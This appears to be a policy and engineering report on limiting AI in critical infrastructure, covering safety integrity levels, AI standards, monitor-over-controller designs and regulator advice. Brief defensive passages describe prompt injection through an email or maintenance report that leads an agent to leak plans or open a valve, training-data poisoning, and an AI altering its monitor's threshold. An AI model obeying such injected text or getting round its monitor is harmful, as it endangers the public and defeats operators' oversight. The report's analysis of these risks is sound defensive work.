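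Congress has enacted very little AI legislation. Of the selected bills in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on sexual images published without the subject's consent, had become law. Some of the other bills would restrict AI by field, though not always in the fields that supporters of a domain limit would choose. The SAFE Bet Act, for instance, would restrict AI in entertainment by limiting how sports betting companies use it to track bets and target customers. Another bill would stop certain private Medicare plans from using AI to refuse approval for treatment unless a qualified physician had reviewed the decision.

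### Why nuclear launch was easier

The clearest precedent for keeping AI out of a field concerns the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control that decision. The following month the United States adopted an annual defence act with a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are policy commitments, without a treaty or inspectors. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu and other members of Congress introduced a bill to ban federal spending on launches by autonomous AI, but that Congress did not pass it.

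Governments found it easier to agree to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands than they would to ban AI from the power industry. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their governments control the systems themselves. Requiring a person to make the decision doesn't deprive any company of profit or raise any customer's bills. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody could call it back. Each government also doesn't want software to start a war on its behalf, so it has a reason to keep the decision in human hands whatever its rivals do.

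It is easier to argue that AI's benefits justify its risks in water and power systems than in nuclear weapons control, because most errors would do far less harm than a nuclear launch. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, some with too few staff, and AI could save them money. A ban would also remove AI that utilities already use.

The nuclear commitments may also be weaker than they look. No inspector can check the software in a rival's command system. A government that expected only a few minutes' warning of an attack might be tempted to automate its response.

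The precedent is also narrower than a ban on AI in nuclear forces, since it concerns only one decision. The closest equivalent for infrastructure would be a rule about a single dangerous action, such as overriding a reactor's emergency shutdown, rather than a rule about the whole electricity industry.

### Which version each regime resembles

None of these regimes resembles version 1, which bans all AI, or version 2, which bans general-purpose AI. The EU singles out much the same components as version 4, but lets AI perform a safety function if the supplier meets the conditions.

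| Regime | Status | Closest version of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III, point 2 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | 5 (AI only after assurance), for safety components |
| California's SB 833 | Bill | 3 (no autonomous control) |
| California's SB 1011, first text | Bill, later amended | 3, with the testing of version 5 |
| California's SB 1011, amended text | Bill, inactive since May 2026 | 5, with the human approval of version 3 |
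| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law | A weak form of 5, since the policy comes after deployment |
| China's 2021 infrastructure regulations | Law | A weak form of 5, for network products in general |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | None, because it restricts models rather than uses |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Policy | 3, for a single decision |

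## How do safety standards treat AI components?

Laws such as the EU AI Act leave much of the engineering to technical standards, many of which are still unfinished. Safety functions are better covered, because the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has had a general standard for them, IEC 61508, since 1998. The standard does not forbid AI, but for demanding safety functions it requires evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce for a complex learned model.

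### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter for Norwegian engineering students, describes IEC 61508 as a framework on which industries have built their own standards, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. Engineers begin with a piece of equipment and its ordinary control system. They list the events that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be, and compare that risk with what authorities, the company or society will accept. If the risk is too high, they add safety functions.

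If a steam turbine is driving a generator at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the generator suddenly loses its electrical load, the turbine speeds up and can burst. If the turbine's control system would allow a burst once every 10 years, and the company will accept one every 20,000 years, the company needs a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 2,000. An emergency trip that shuts off the steam would be enough if it failed no more than once in every 2,000 times it was needed.

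The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, like the turbine trip, which falls under SIL 3. The hourly rates apply to functions that a plant needs more often or that run all the time. Some industries avoid SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

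### Why assessors examine how developers write software

A valve can stick because of rust or wear, and engineers can estimate how often that happens from the records of thousands of valves. Software does not wear out, but a programmer's mistake is in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, which might be tomorrow or in 30 years. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and they can eliminate its cause only by changing the design or the way they work.

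Since nobody can look up a failure rate for new software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods and makes them stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through to the code and tests, avoid risky programming practices and check the effects of every change. Lundteigen describes a SIL as partly a measure of the effort required, because calculated failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure.

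Evidence of careful development is only indirect evidence of safety. A careful team can still write a fatal bug, and no formula converts ten code reviews into a failure rate of one per 10 million hours. Assessors accept this evidence because they have long experience of how careful development affects ordinary software, but they have much less experience of how it affects neural networks.

### Where learned models do not fit

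An international committee addressed the mismatch in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Much of the difficulty starts with writing the specification. An engineer can specify a shutdown rule precisely, such as "trip above 3,300 rpm". The developers of a system that stops a vehicle for pedestrians might write "detect all pedestrians", but they would then have to define every kind of pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair. In practice, developers rely on training data instead of a full definition, and a model can't learn what isn't in the data.

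With ordinary software, engineers can add a protection against one hazard and test it separately. But if they add training examples to help a model deal with ice in a pipe, its response to a blocked filter may change too. Engineers can also use the structure of an ordinary program's code to choose efficient tests, which they can't do with a model.

A model can also become unsafe without changing. If a technician replaces a sensor with one that gives slightly different readings, the model receives data that differs from its training data. The readings may also stay the same while their meaning changes. For example, if a model learned how close a worker may safely stand to a machine, and the factory later runs the machine faster, the model would still approve a distance that has become dangerous.

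These problems come mainly from the numbers a neural network has learned. Developers can still write the code that runs the network in the conventional way. Under TR 5469, existing standards would apply to a model simple enough for people to analyse and verify its learned numbers. The readable decision trees that did well on simulated grids are promising for this reason, although large trees soon become too complicated to follow.

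According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the software part of the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above because it can make software harder to understand, predict and test. That reading is probably too broad, because the entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and so covers only AI that corrects faults, a small part of what people now use AI for. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may use such a technique after justifying it to the assessor. Few developers would want to make that case when a simpler device would work, such as a speed switch to trip a turbine.

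### 3,400 years of testing

If assessors can't judge a model by how developers made it, they could try to judge it by its record. Suppose an AI system controls a machine continuously and nothing else would prevent an accident. To meet SIL 3, the AI system must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

If failures happen at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*λT*) = 0.05 gives *T* ≈ 3/*λ*. At the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the test takes 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one unit. SIL 1 would take 34 years and SIL 4 about 34,000. If the system fails once during the SIL 3 test, the total needed rises to about 47 million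 hours.

Testing many units at once shortens the wait. A thousand identical pumps would accumulate 30 million hours of operation in 3.4 years. But if the model fails only in an exceptionally cold winter, all thousand could run through three mild winters without failing. The developer also has to keep the model unchanged during the test. If an update replaces it every six months, each version accumulates about 4.4 million hours, enough to support SIL 2 but not SIL 3.

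Simulation is faster still. A thousand computers, each running a simulated plant at 1,000 times normal speed, would cover 30 million hours of operation in 30 hours. Testers can also include far more of the rare, dangerous events than a real plant would experience. But the test can miss failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out. Suppose a kind of ice blockage makes the model fail once every 5 million hours, and the simulator doesn't include ice. The test would find no failures, even though the system fails twice as often as SIL 3 allows. TR 5469 therefore recommends checking simulations against physical tests, which can reveal details the programmers overlooked, such as a slow actuator.

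For a function that a plant rarely needs, such as the turbine trip, testers count demands instead of hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 2,000 demands takes about 6,000 successful trips in a row. With an artificial speed signal, engineers could run one an hour and finish in 250 days. These tests are convincing for a device that compares one number with a limit. For a model that combines vibration, temperature and sound, they are good evidence only if they resemble the emergencies that will happen.

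Redundancy, the use of several systems where one would do, can make the protection itself more reliable. Suppose two learned models watch the turbine, either can shut it down, and each misses one emergency in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each model's failures come from a flaw they share, both will miss about one in 900. The shared flaw accounts for over 90% of the remaining risk, so improving the models separately would hardly reduce that risk. Developers can use different teams, training data and sensors to make shared flaws less likely. But they would have to show that this worked, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

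AI could still be used in safety functions at SIL 1, where the reliability targets are achievable. At SIL 3, neither the usual evidence about development nor a realistic amount of testing is enough for a model that nobody can analyse. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls it an open question how to verify machine-learning subsystems for safety-critical uses.

### Usage levels and technology classes

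TR 5469 gives a method for deciding how much of this evidence an AI component needs. Engineers first classify the component by its connection to a safety function.

| Usage level | Connection to the safety function | Example for the turbine |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of it, and can make its decisions | A model decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of it, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the trip's sensors for faults |
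| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | A model writes the trip's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A model suggests tests for the trip |
| C | Outside it, but can affect it indirectly | A model controls the steam and sometimes causes trips |
| D | Outside it, and isolated so that it cannot affect it | A model on a separate computer forecasts repair costs |

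The examples are illustrative, and engineers could dispute some of them. The B levels are useful because they cover AI-written controller code, which every version of the domain limit would allow.

Engineers then put the technology into one of three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. TR 5469 states that deep learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III, but it does not classify particular products.

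As part of the extra evidence for a class II model, engineers check that the test data covers every hazard they have identified and all reasonable variations of it. The data must include enough varied examples of each, and small changes to the input should not produce very different answers. A team working on a pump, for example, would need many examples of a blocked inlet, including slow blockages and ones that happen while a sensor is faulty.

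Class III technology is acceptable only at level D. An LLM agent would probably be in class III, since nobody can list its possible inputs. If it controlled the steam valve and its mistakes sometimes caused trips, it would be at level C, and the scheme would offer no accepted way to use it, even if a separate device handled the emergencies. The security agencies object to LLMs making safety decisions, but that objection does not cover this use.

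*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how developers can use level D. Its AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space, to help operators understand the situation. Because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the AI, the researchers place the AI outside the safety function. This seems correct under the scheme, but a level D component can still cause harm. If the display wrongly shows a corridor as clear, an operator might send someone into it before the shutdown has made the area safe.

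TR 5469 is guidance and imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will give examples. Its comment period closed on April 10, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, opened a draft of the edition's general requirements for comment. The draft covers class I software, and class II software if developers also follow TS 22440, but it does not extend the same permission to class III. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification about AI among the main changes, and IEC says the software part has a separate annex for data-driven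 systems, but most of the detail is in outside guidance. A manufacturer that wants to certify a learned model will therefore need both TS 22440 and the new edition.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

An AI may be too complicated to verify, but engineers can avoid much of the problem by letting it run the equipment while a conventional device, simple enough to verify, detects danger and overrides the AI.

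Suppose a learned model adjusts the turbine's steam valve to save fuel. A separate monitor, with its own speed sensors and valve, cuts off the steam when the speed passes 3,300 rpm, whatever the model is doing. The monitor's program only compares two numbers, so engineers can test it thoroughly and perhaps prove it correct.

The limit has to allow for the time it takes to stop the steam. Suppose the limit is 3,300 rpm, and the turbine would burst at 3,600 rpm and can gain 300 rpm every second after losing its load. If the steam stops within 0.3 seconds of the turbine reaching the limit, the speed peaks at about 3,390 rpm. If the valve takes 1.5 seconds, the turbine would reach 3,750 rpm, so it bursts even though the monitor detected the overspeed in time. The company would have to lower the limit or fit a faster valve.

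The rate of bursts is how often the monitor has to act multiplied by its chance of failing. If the AI lets the turbine overspeed once every 10 years and the monitor fails once in 2,000 times, a burst will happen once in 20,000 years. If the AI lets it overspeed ten times as often, or once a year, a burst will happen once in 2,000 years. The monitor would also no longer count as low-demand in the SIL table, so engineers would have to assess it against the table's hourly failure rates.

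Adding the monitor greatly reduces the evidence needed about the AI. To show with 95% confidence that the AI alone would cause a burst less than once in 20,000 years, an operator would need about 60,000 turbine-years without a burst. With the monitor, the operator only has to show that the AI causes an overspeed less than once in 10 years. That takes 30 turbine-years without an overspeed, or one year with 30 turbines.

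The calculation assumes that the monitor is independent of the AI. If the AI can change the 3,300 rpm setting, or if the AI and the monitor rely on the same faulty sensor, one failure may disable both. A monitor that checks only speed may also miss other damage. An AI that keeps changing the steam flow could slowly crack the turbine's blades at a normal 3,000 rpm.

A chlorine pump is harder to protect. Engineers could let a model choose any dose within fixed limits, but the right dose depends on the water. After a storm washes sewage into a reservoir, a dose that was safe yesterday may be too low. If the limits are so narrow that every permitted dose is nearly the same, there is little point in using AI. Stopping the pump isn't safe either, because untreated water would continue to flow. A better design would switch to a conventional controller that gives a slightly wasteful but adequate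 dose, and stop the water supply only if that controller failed too.

If a shared flaw made the AI at 50 power stations misbehave on the same afternoon, each station's monitor might correctly shut down its turbine to protect it, but the combined shutdowns would leave the country without electricity. Monitors inside each station therefore need to be combined with limits on how many stations may use the same model, or with enough reserve power to cope when all the affected stations stop.

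A human supervisor cannot easily replace the monitor. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because he doesn't know there is black ice on the road and can't see why the car is going so slowly. If a turbine has to be stopped within a second or so, a person would usually be too late anyway.

### Nuclear power, aviation and railways

The nuclear industry has its own software standard, IEC 60880. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* interprets it as banning AI from the most important computer systems in nuclear plants. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. It contains principles rather than binding rules and builds on established safety engineering. A plant could therefore use AI to search its documents, as Diablo Canyon does, long before a regulator would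 accept a machine-learning model in a reactor's shutdown system.

Aviation regulators are trying to create a specific path to approval for AI components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists pilots and other staff or works alongside them. In November 2025 it sought comments on proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The standards organisations EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process for developing and certifying aircraft and air traffic products that contain AI. This approach is closest to version 5 of the domain limit, which allows AI only after assurance.

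European railways are more cautious. Their software standard, EN 50716, makes no recommendation for or against AI in software with the lowest integrity requirements and is stricter about safety functions. A draft amendment of April 2026, described in iTeh's *Railway Applications*, would add advice on AI without changing any technical requirement. Its drafters list four problems that they are not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those now in development:

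- Training data may leave out situations that will occur on a real railway.
- Testers cannot see the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it they have tested.
- A model may have learned something other than the intended function.
- Models can be vulnerable to deliberate attacks and may rely on patterns that are not real causes.

The drafters are much more relaxed about engineers using AI as a tool. They describe using generative AI to write code, prepare test cases and compare test results with the expected results. The architecture table that discourages AI in safety functions does not directly apply to such tools. But a railway company would have to record which version of a model it used and might need to keep a local copy, because a supplier can change or withdraw a cloud service. A signalling system can outlast several generations of AI model, and an investigator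 may later need to know how engineers produced its code.

| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | In force since 2010 |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Voting closed on November 13, 2026, but not yet published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 as guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development at its latest listings |
| Joint nuclear regulators' paper | Published in 2024 as advice |
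| EASA's proposed specifications | Put out for comment in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Still a draft in 2025 |
| EN 50716 amendment on AI | Draft, with publication planned for April 2027 |

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as expected in early 2027. Until then, assessors are using an edition older than almost all the AI that companies want them to assess.

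### Should AI have to meet the existing thresholds?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs) should have to meet the same risk thresholds as any other technology in critical systems. Some AI developers would prefer new measures of safety. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, but they point out that military and civilian safety standards influence each other.

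Khlaaf and Myers West trace the thresholds to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people routinely accept, and suggested a far lower target for designers. He thought experts in a democracy should calculate the risks and let the public and its representatives decide which are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies are now doing both, and using a supposed arms race with China to justify lower standards.

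They also reject average human performance as the test for AI. AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and harder to predict, so a model that makes fewer mistakes than an operator could still make worse ones. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone, but the comparison with people still matters because an AI that is safer than the person it replaces would prevent accidents. Engineers already include people in their calculations, and typically assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. A model that replaces the operator could reasonably be required to beat that figure, including in unusual conditions. The requirement should be SIL 3 if the model replaces the turbine trip.

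AI also has no single threshold to meet. IEC 61508 defines the safety integrity levels, but an authority or the company itself can set the acceptable risk behind them. The argument is therefore strongest as a demand for equal treatment within each industry. For example, a waterworks that would reject a conventional controller for failing once a year should also reject an AI controller that fails that often.

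Critics of this approach can reply that standards based on how developers work may shut out safer technology. IEC 61508 grew out of such a dispute. Until the 1980s, emergency shutdown systems used electromechanical relays. Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, arguing that software was hard to understand and verify, could contain undetected faults for years and was too easy to change. But programmable controllers turned out to be better than relays at detecting their own faults, and engineers could use them to protect plants too large and complex for relays. People now make nearly the same complaints about neural networks as those engineers made about software.

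The history of software in safety systems gives both sides reason for some patience. The doubters were right that software could kill. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that used software in place of hardware safeguards, gave massive overdoses to six patients. Software became acceptable in safety systems after engineers developed methods for controlling its faults, and equivalent methods for LLMs do not yet exist. Carchidi cites the defence analyst Mary Cummings, who contrasts the 30 years of military research behind drones with generative AI, which went into wide use without comparable testing.

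In the meantime, a plant can get some of the benefit of AI by adding it to conventional protection. Suppose a conventional gas detector misses one leak in 100. The plant adds a learned detector that can raise an alarm but never silence one. If it catches 80% of the leaks the first detector misses, only one leak in 500 would escape both. Even a bad model could not make the conventional detector miss more leaks, but it could cause false alarms, which cost money and might lead staff to ignore real ones.

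However, the plant could not count the extra protection towards its SIL without evidence for the learned detector. It would pay for two detectors but get credit for only one, so many companies would probably not install the learned one. Standards bodies could improve this by giving limited credit for good test results. If the two detectors together caught about 1,500 realistic leaks in a row, that would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 500. A laboratory could run that many tests in a few months, so the plant would not have to wait 3,400 years for evidence.

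## What do security agencies and sector regulators advise?

Security agencies and energy regulators mostly advise infrastructure operators on how to use AI safely rather than telling them to avoid it. The most detailed advice comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. They accept using AI to give advice, want limits on its control of equipment, and come close to ruling out LLMs for safety decisions. Their guidance isn't binding. North American utilities do have to follow security rules, but those rules contain little about whether an AI system makes good decisions.

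### Four principles

The nine agencies set out their advice in CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They ask operators to do four things:

1. Understand AI, including how developers should secure it and how staff can lose skills by relying on it.
2. Decide whether the plant needs AI, after checking whether an established technology would do the job.
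3. Make named people responsible for the AI, and test it before and after it enters service.
4. Build in human oversight and a safe way for the AI to fail.

The agencies also give examples of AI at different levels of the Purdue model. At Level 2, predictive models look for early signs of faulty equipment and alert an operator. At Level 3, the models estimate when machines need maintenance or recommend what operators should do. LLMs and agents appear only in the business network (Levels 4 and 5). These examples describe common and possible uses, so putting an LLM at Level 2 would be unusual but would not break a rule.

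### Ten risks

The agencies list ten risks of using AI in operational technology (OT). The waterworks examples in this table are invented, and the last column gives part of the agencies' advice.

| Risk | Example at a waterworks | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Instructions hidden in an email make an LLM reveal the plant's network plan | Control access and track what data leaves |
| Poor data | A faulty sensor teaches a model the wrong chlorine level | Have experienced operators help select the data |
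| Model drift | A new filter changes the readings, and predictions get worse | Keep checking the model against new data |
| Lack of explanation | Engineers cannot find out why a model slowed a pump | Use models that people can interpret, where possible |
| False alarms | Staff start to ignore warnings | Keep false alarms rare and explain each alarm |
| Failure to comply with rules | The company cannot show an auditor why a dose changed | Record the AI's inputs and outputs |
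| Dependence | Staff forget how to set the dose by hand | Train staff to check the AI with other instruments |
| Incompatible equipment | An old controller cannot read the AI's data format | Test the connection away from the plant |
| Complexity | A fault takes longer to trace | Consider simpler technology first |
| Unreliability | An LLM invents a reading | Keep LLMs out of safety decisions |

The agencies' firmest judgement is about reliability. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that LLMs can produce false but plausible information. They conclude that AI "such as LLMs" therefore "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

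The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, so their warning covers decisions such as whether to trip a turbine. It does not cover an LLM that schedules the turbine's inspections, although a bad schedule could also lead to an accident. The agencies also do not say what error rate would change their minds, so a developer who wanted to prove them wrong would have to find a target elsewhere, such as a safety integrity level. A blunt warning is still useful to a small water company that has no AI specialist and needs to answer a salesperson quickly.

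### Control, testing and vendors

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's control of equipment when no person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. If an AI system changes how equipment runs, they suggest using safety thresholds or separate sensors to decide when a person must step in.

Suppose a waterworks lets its AI change the chlorine dose by up to 5% at a time and asks an operator to approve anything larger. If the AI can make a change every ten minutes, six 5% increases would raise the dose by 34% in an hour without any approval. So the company would also need to limit the total change.

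For AI that only gives advice, the agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it a standing connection back into the OT network. An attacker who took over the AI could still mislead the staff, but would have no standing connection through which to open a valve. An operator who wants AI to run equipment has to give up some of this protection, because the AI's commands must reach the OT network.

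The agencies advise operators to begin testing on equipment set aside for it. Early tests can be simple and quick, but later ones should use realistic systems with real hardware. Testing should continue in the working plant only after that. The agencies also want operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their emergency plans. They don't set a minimum number of tests or a pass mark.

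Another piece of advice is to record the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether the AI or a technician closed a valve. This would immediately help utilities that cannot reconstruct what their AI did.

The agencies want operators to ask vendors which AI features a product contains and where the models run. Vendors should warn customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice, and operators should be able to turn AI features off. These terms would help the water company whose alarm software gained an LLM in an update. But a company that serves 3,000 homes has little bargaining power with a multinational supplier. Small companies could get better terms by buying together, or a regulator could require the terms for everyone.

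Vendors may also want to train their models on a plant's data. The agencies warn that a model can retain information about sensor readings that would otherwise soon lose their value. They also warn that network diagrams and safety logic stay useful to attackers for years. Collecting all this data in one place for an AI project makes it easier to steal.

### Would the generator model pass?

To show how an operator might judge an AI system, the agencies describe a fictional company whose model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The company wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. It also requires that the system rarely raise false alarms, protect its data and log access to them, and use no more than 80% of the network's capacity to collect the data.

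To illustrate the decision with invented figures, suppose a company has 100 generators and two fail each month. A failure stops a generator for 100 hours and costs $300,000. A planned repair takes 20 hours and costs $80,000. The model predicts 90% of failures, but each month it also raises an alarm for 5% of the healthy generators. The company would get about 6.7 alarms a month, of which only 1.8 would be real. A technician can tell which are real with a $2,000 inspection while the generator is running.

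| Policy | Hours lost a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | $600,000 |
| Inspect after each alarm, then repair if needed | 56 | $217,000 |
| Repair after every alarm | 154 | $596,000 |

The model easily meets both targets with inspections, but without them it cuts downtime by 23% and costs by less than 1%, missing both. It is equally accurate in each case, and the difference comes entirely from what people do with its alarms. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones, rather than look only at the share of failures a model catches.

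The company could get enough evidence in a year. Suppose it runs the model for that long without acting on its predictions, and the model catches 22 of 24 failures. The true rate could be anywhere from 73% to 99%, but even at 73%, the model would cut downtime by 58% if technicians inspected each machine it flagged. That evidence is enough because a missed failure does no more harm than it would have without the AI, as long as the company keeps its ordinary inspections. The turbine trip needs far stronger evidence because a missed emergency could kill someone.

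A company with only one such generator would see a failure about once every four years, so it would have to rely on the vendor's data from other customers. It should ask whether those customers' generators were the same type and ran under similar loads.

One target of the agencies' fictional company is a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, which combines running time, speed and quality. This fleet could not meet that target, because its 100 generators lose less than 0.3% of their hours to failures, so even perfect predictions could not improve their running time by 10%. Operators should therefore set their own targets instead of copying the example.

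### Ofgem's approach

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published its first guidance on AI in May 2025 and replaced it a year later with *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026). The new version has more advice on explaining AI's outputs, which reflects the sector's growing use of AI agents and other advanced systems.

Ofgem states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", whereas other systems may be. This overstates the difference, since nobody can test every state of a large conventional program either. Ofgem concludes that operators should treat AI as one component of a larger system, not that AI should be banned. Because the AI's reliability may be impossible to determine, the equipment and people around it have to provide much of the system's reliability. Engineers use the same reasoning when they put a simple monitor over a complex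 controller.

Ofgem accepts that AI may act as well as advise. Its examples include AI that controls battery storage, and security software that responds to a threat by changing how much energy generators supply. It warns that such systems could cause inappropriate shutdowns that spread, and suggests surrounding them with protective systems that keep the equipment in a safe state. It does not expressly forbid using AI in those protective systems.

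Ofgem prefers to judge outcomes because detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so fast. This is a good objection to a long rulebook, but a weaker one to a short rule on one dangerous action, such as "no AI may disable an emergency shutdown", because regulators could write that rule without predicting how AI will develop.

The approach also lets a company use a "black box", a system whose workings nobody can follow, if it takes precautions and decides that it can tolerate the remaining risk. Other people would bear much of that risk, so the company might tolerate more of it than the public would. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its licence conditions, and using AI is no excuse. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum fine would be £200 million. If its AI caused a blackout that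 cost the country £5 billion, others would bear most of the loss.

Ofgem also holds regular AI Reg Labs, where companies and specialists discuss difficult uses of AI. Participants in the February 2026 lab concluded that the benefits of AI come only after a company has shown that it meets safety and security expectations (Ofgem, *AI Reg Lab*, 2026). The July lab considered AI that helps companies decide what to build. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) on the July findings advises companies not to rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by the trade body AMO, adds that AI should support human decisions instead of replacing them.

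It makes sense to demand explanations for an investment plan but allow a black box to run a battery, because a simple device can disconnect a battery that overheats. Only people can catch a plan to build a £300 million power line in the wrong place. They have months to question it, but they need to know the reasons behind it.

### Security rules for computers that happen to run AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's large power systems. Its mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security. In the United States, FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them under the Federal Power Act.

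NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reviews these standards. NERC asked the industry to rank 34 security risks, including an attack on AI tools. In its hypothetical case, someone poisons the data used to train an autonomous voltage system. The system then keeps switching the settings of several transformers back and forth, and some customers lose power. None of the roadmap's recommendations is specific to AI. They focus on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password.

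The CIP standards still cover many AI systems, because the standards apply to the computers that run them. An important test is whether the loss or misuse of a computer could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An AI agent that dispatches power stations would clearly meet this test, but a model that forecasts next week's demand probably would not. If the agent's computer is covered, the utility has to restrict who can use it, manage changes to its software and consider the risks from its suppliers. These duties are stricter for systems that matter more to the grid.

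None of this shows that the agent dispatches power stations well. A utility could protect a badly trained model with strong passwords, pass its security audit, and still lose power because the model made a mistake.

Coverage is also shrinking, and NERC found that most operational technology on the grid now falls outside the categories with the strongest protections. Suppose 30 solar farms of 50 megawatts each use the same AI controller. Each farm may count as low-impact, but one flaw or attack could remove 1,500 megawatts at once, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, acknowledged that the industry is changing faster than the standards.

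In March 2026, FERC approved updated rules for low-impact systems, though NERC notes that multi-factor authentication is still only a suggestion for them. The same month, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that let utilities use virtualisation (running several separate software "computers" on one machine). These changes may make AI systems easier to isolate and protect, but they do not test the systems' judgement.

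The rules may also keep some advanced AI out even though no one has decided to ban it. Most leading LLMs run on their developers' servers, and NERC is still revising the CIP standards to accommodate cloud services. A utility might therefore avoid using a cloud-based LLM in its most important systems because it cannot see how to comply. Such caution can weaken security. In a NERC scenario, a utility cancels a cloud security tool while it waits for guidance, and attackers stay in a company's networks for more than 200 days before they cause a power loss.

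IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, works in a similar way. An operator divides a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level, from 1 for protection against accidental misuse to 4 for protection against highly skilled attackers with large resources. Unlike safety integrity levels, which measure reliability, these levels measure resistance to attackers. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but NERC used them as a benchmark for its own standards.

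A water company that followed IEC 62443 could put its forecasting model in a separate zone, let sensor readings in and block any commands from leaving. This would work whether or not the standards mentioned AI. The standards would help less with an AI agent that has permission to send commands. An attacker might hide instructions in a maintenance report that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent then sent a command to open a valve, the command would come from an authorised account over an approved connection, and the controller would accept it unless someone had also limited which commands the agent may send.

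### May AI advise, act or protect?

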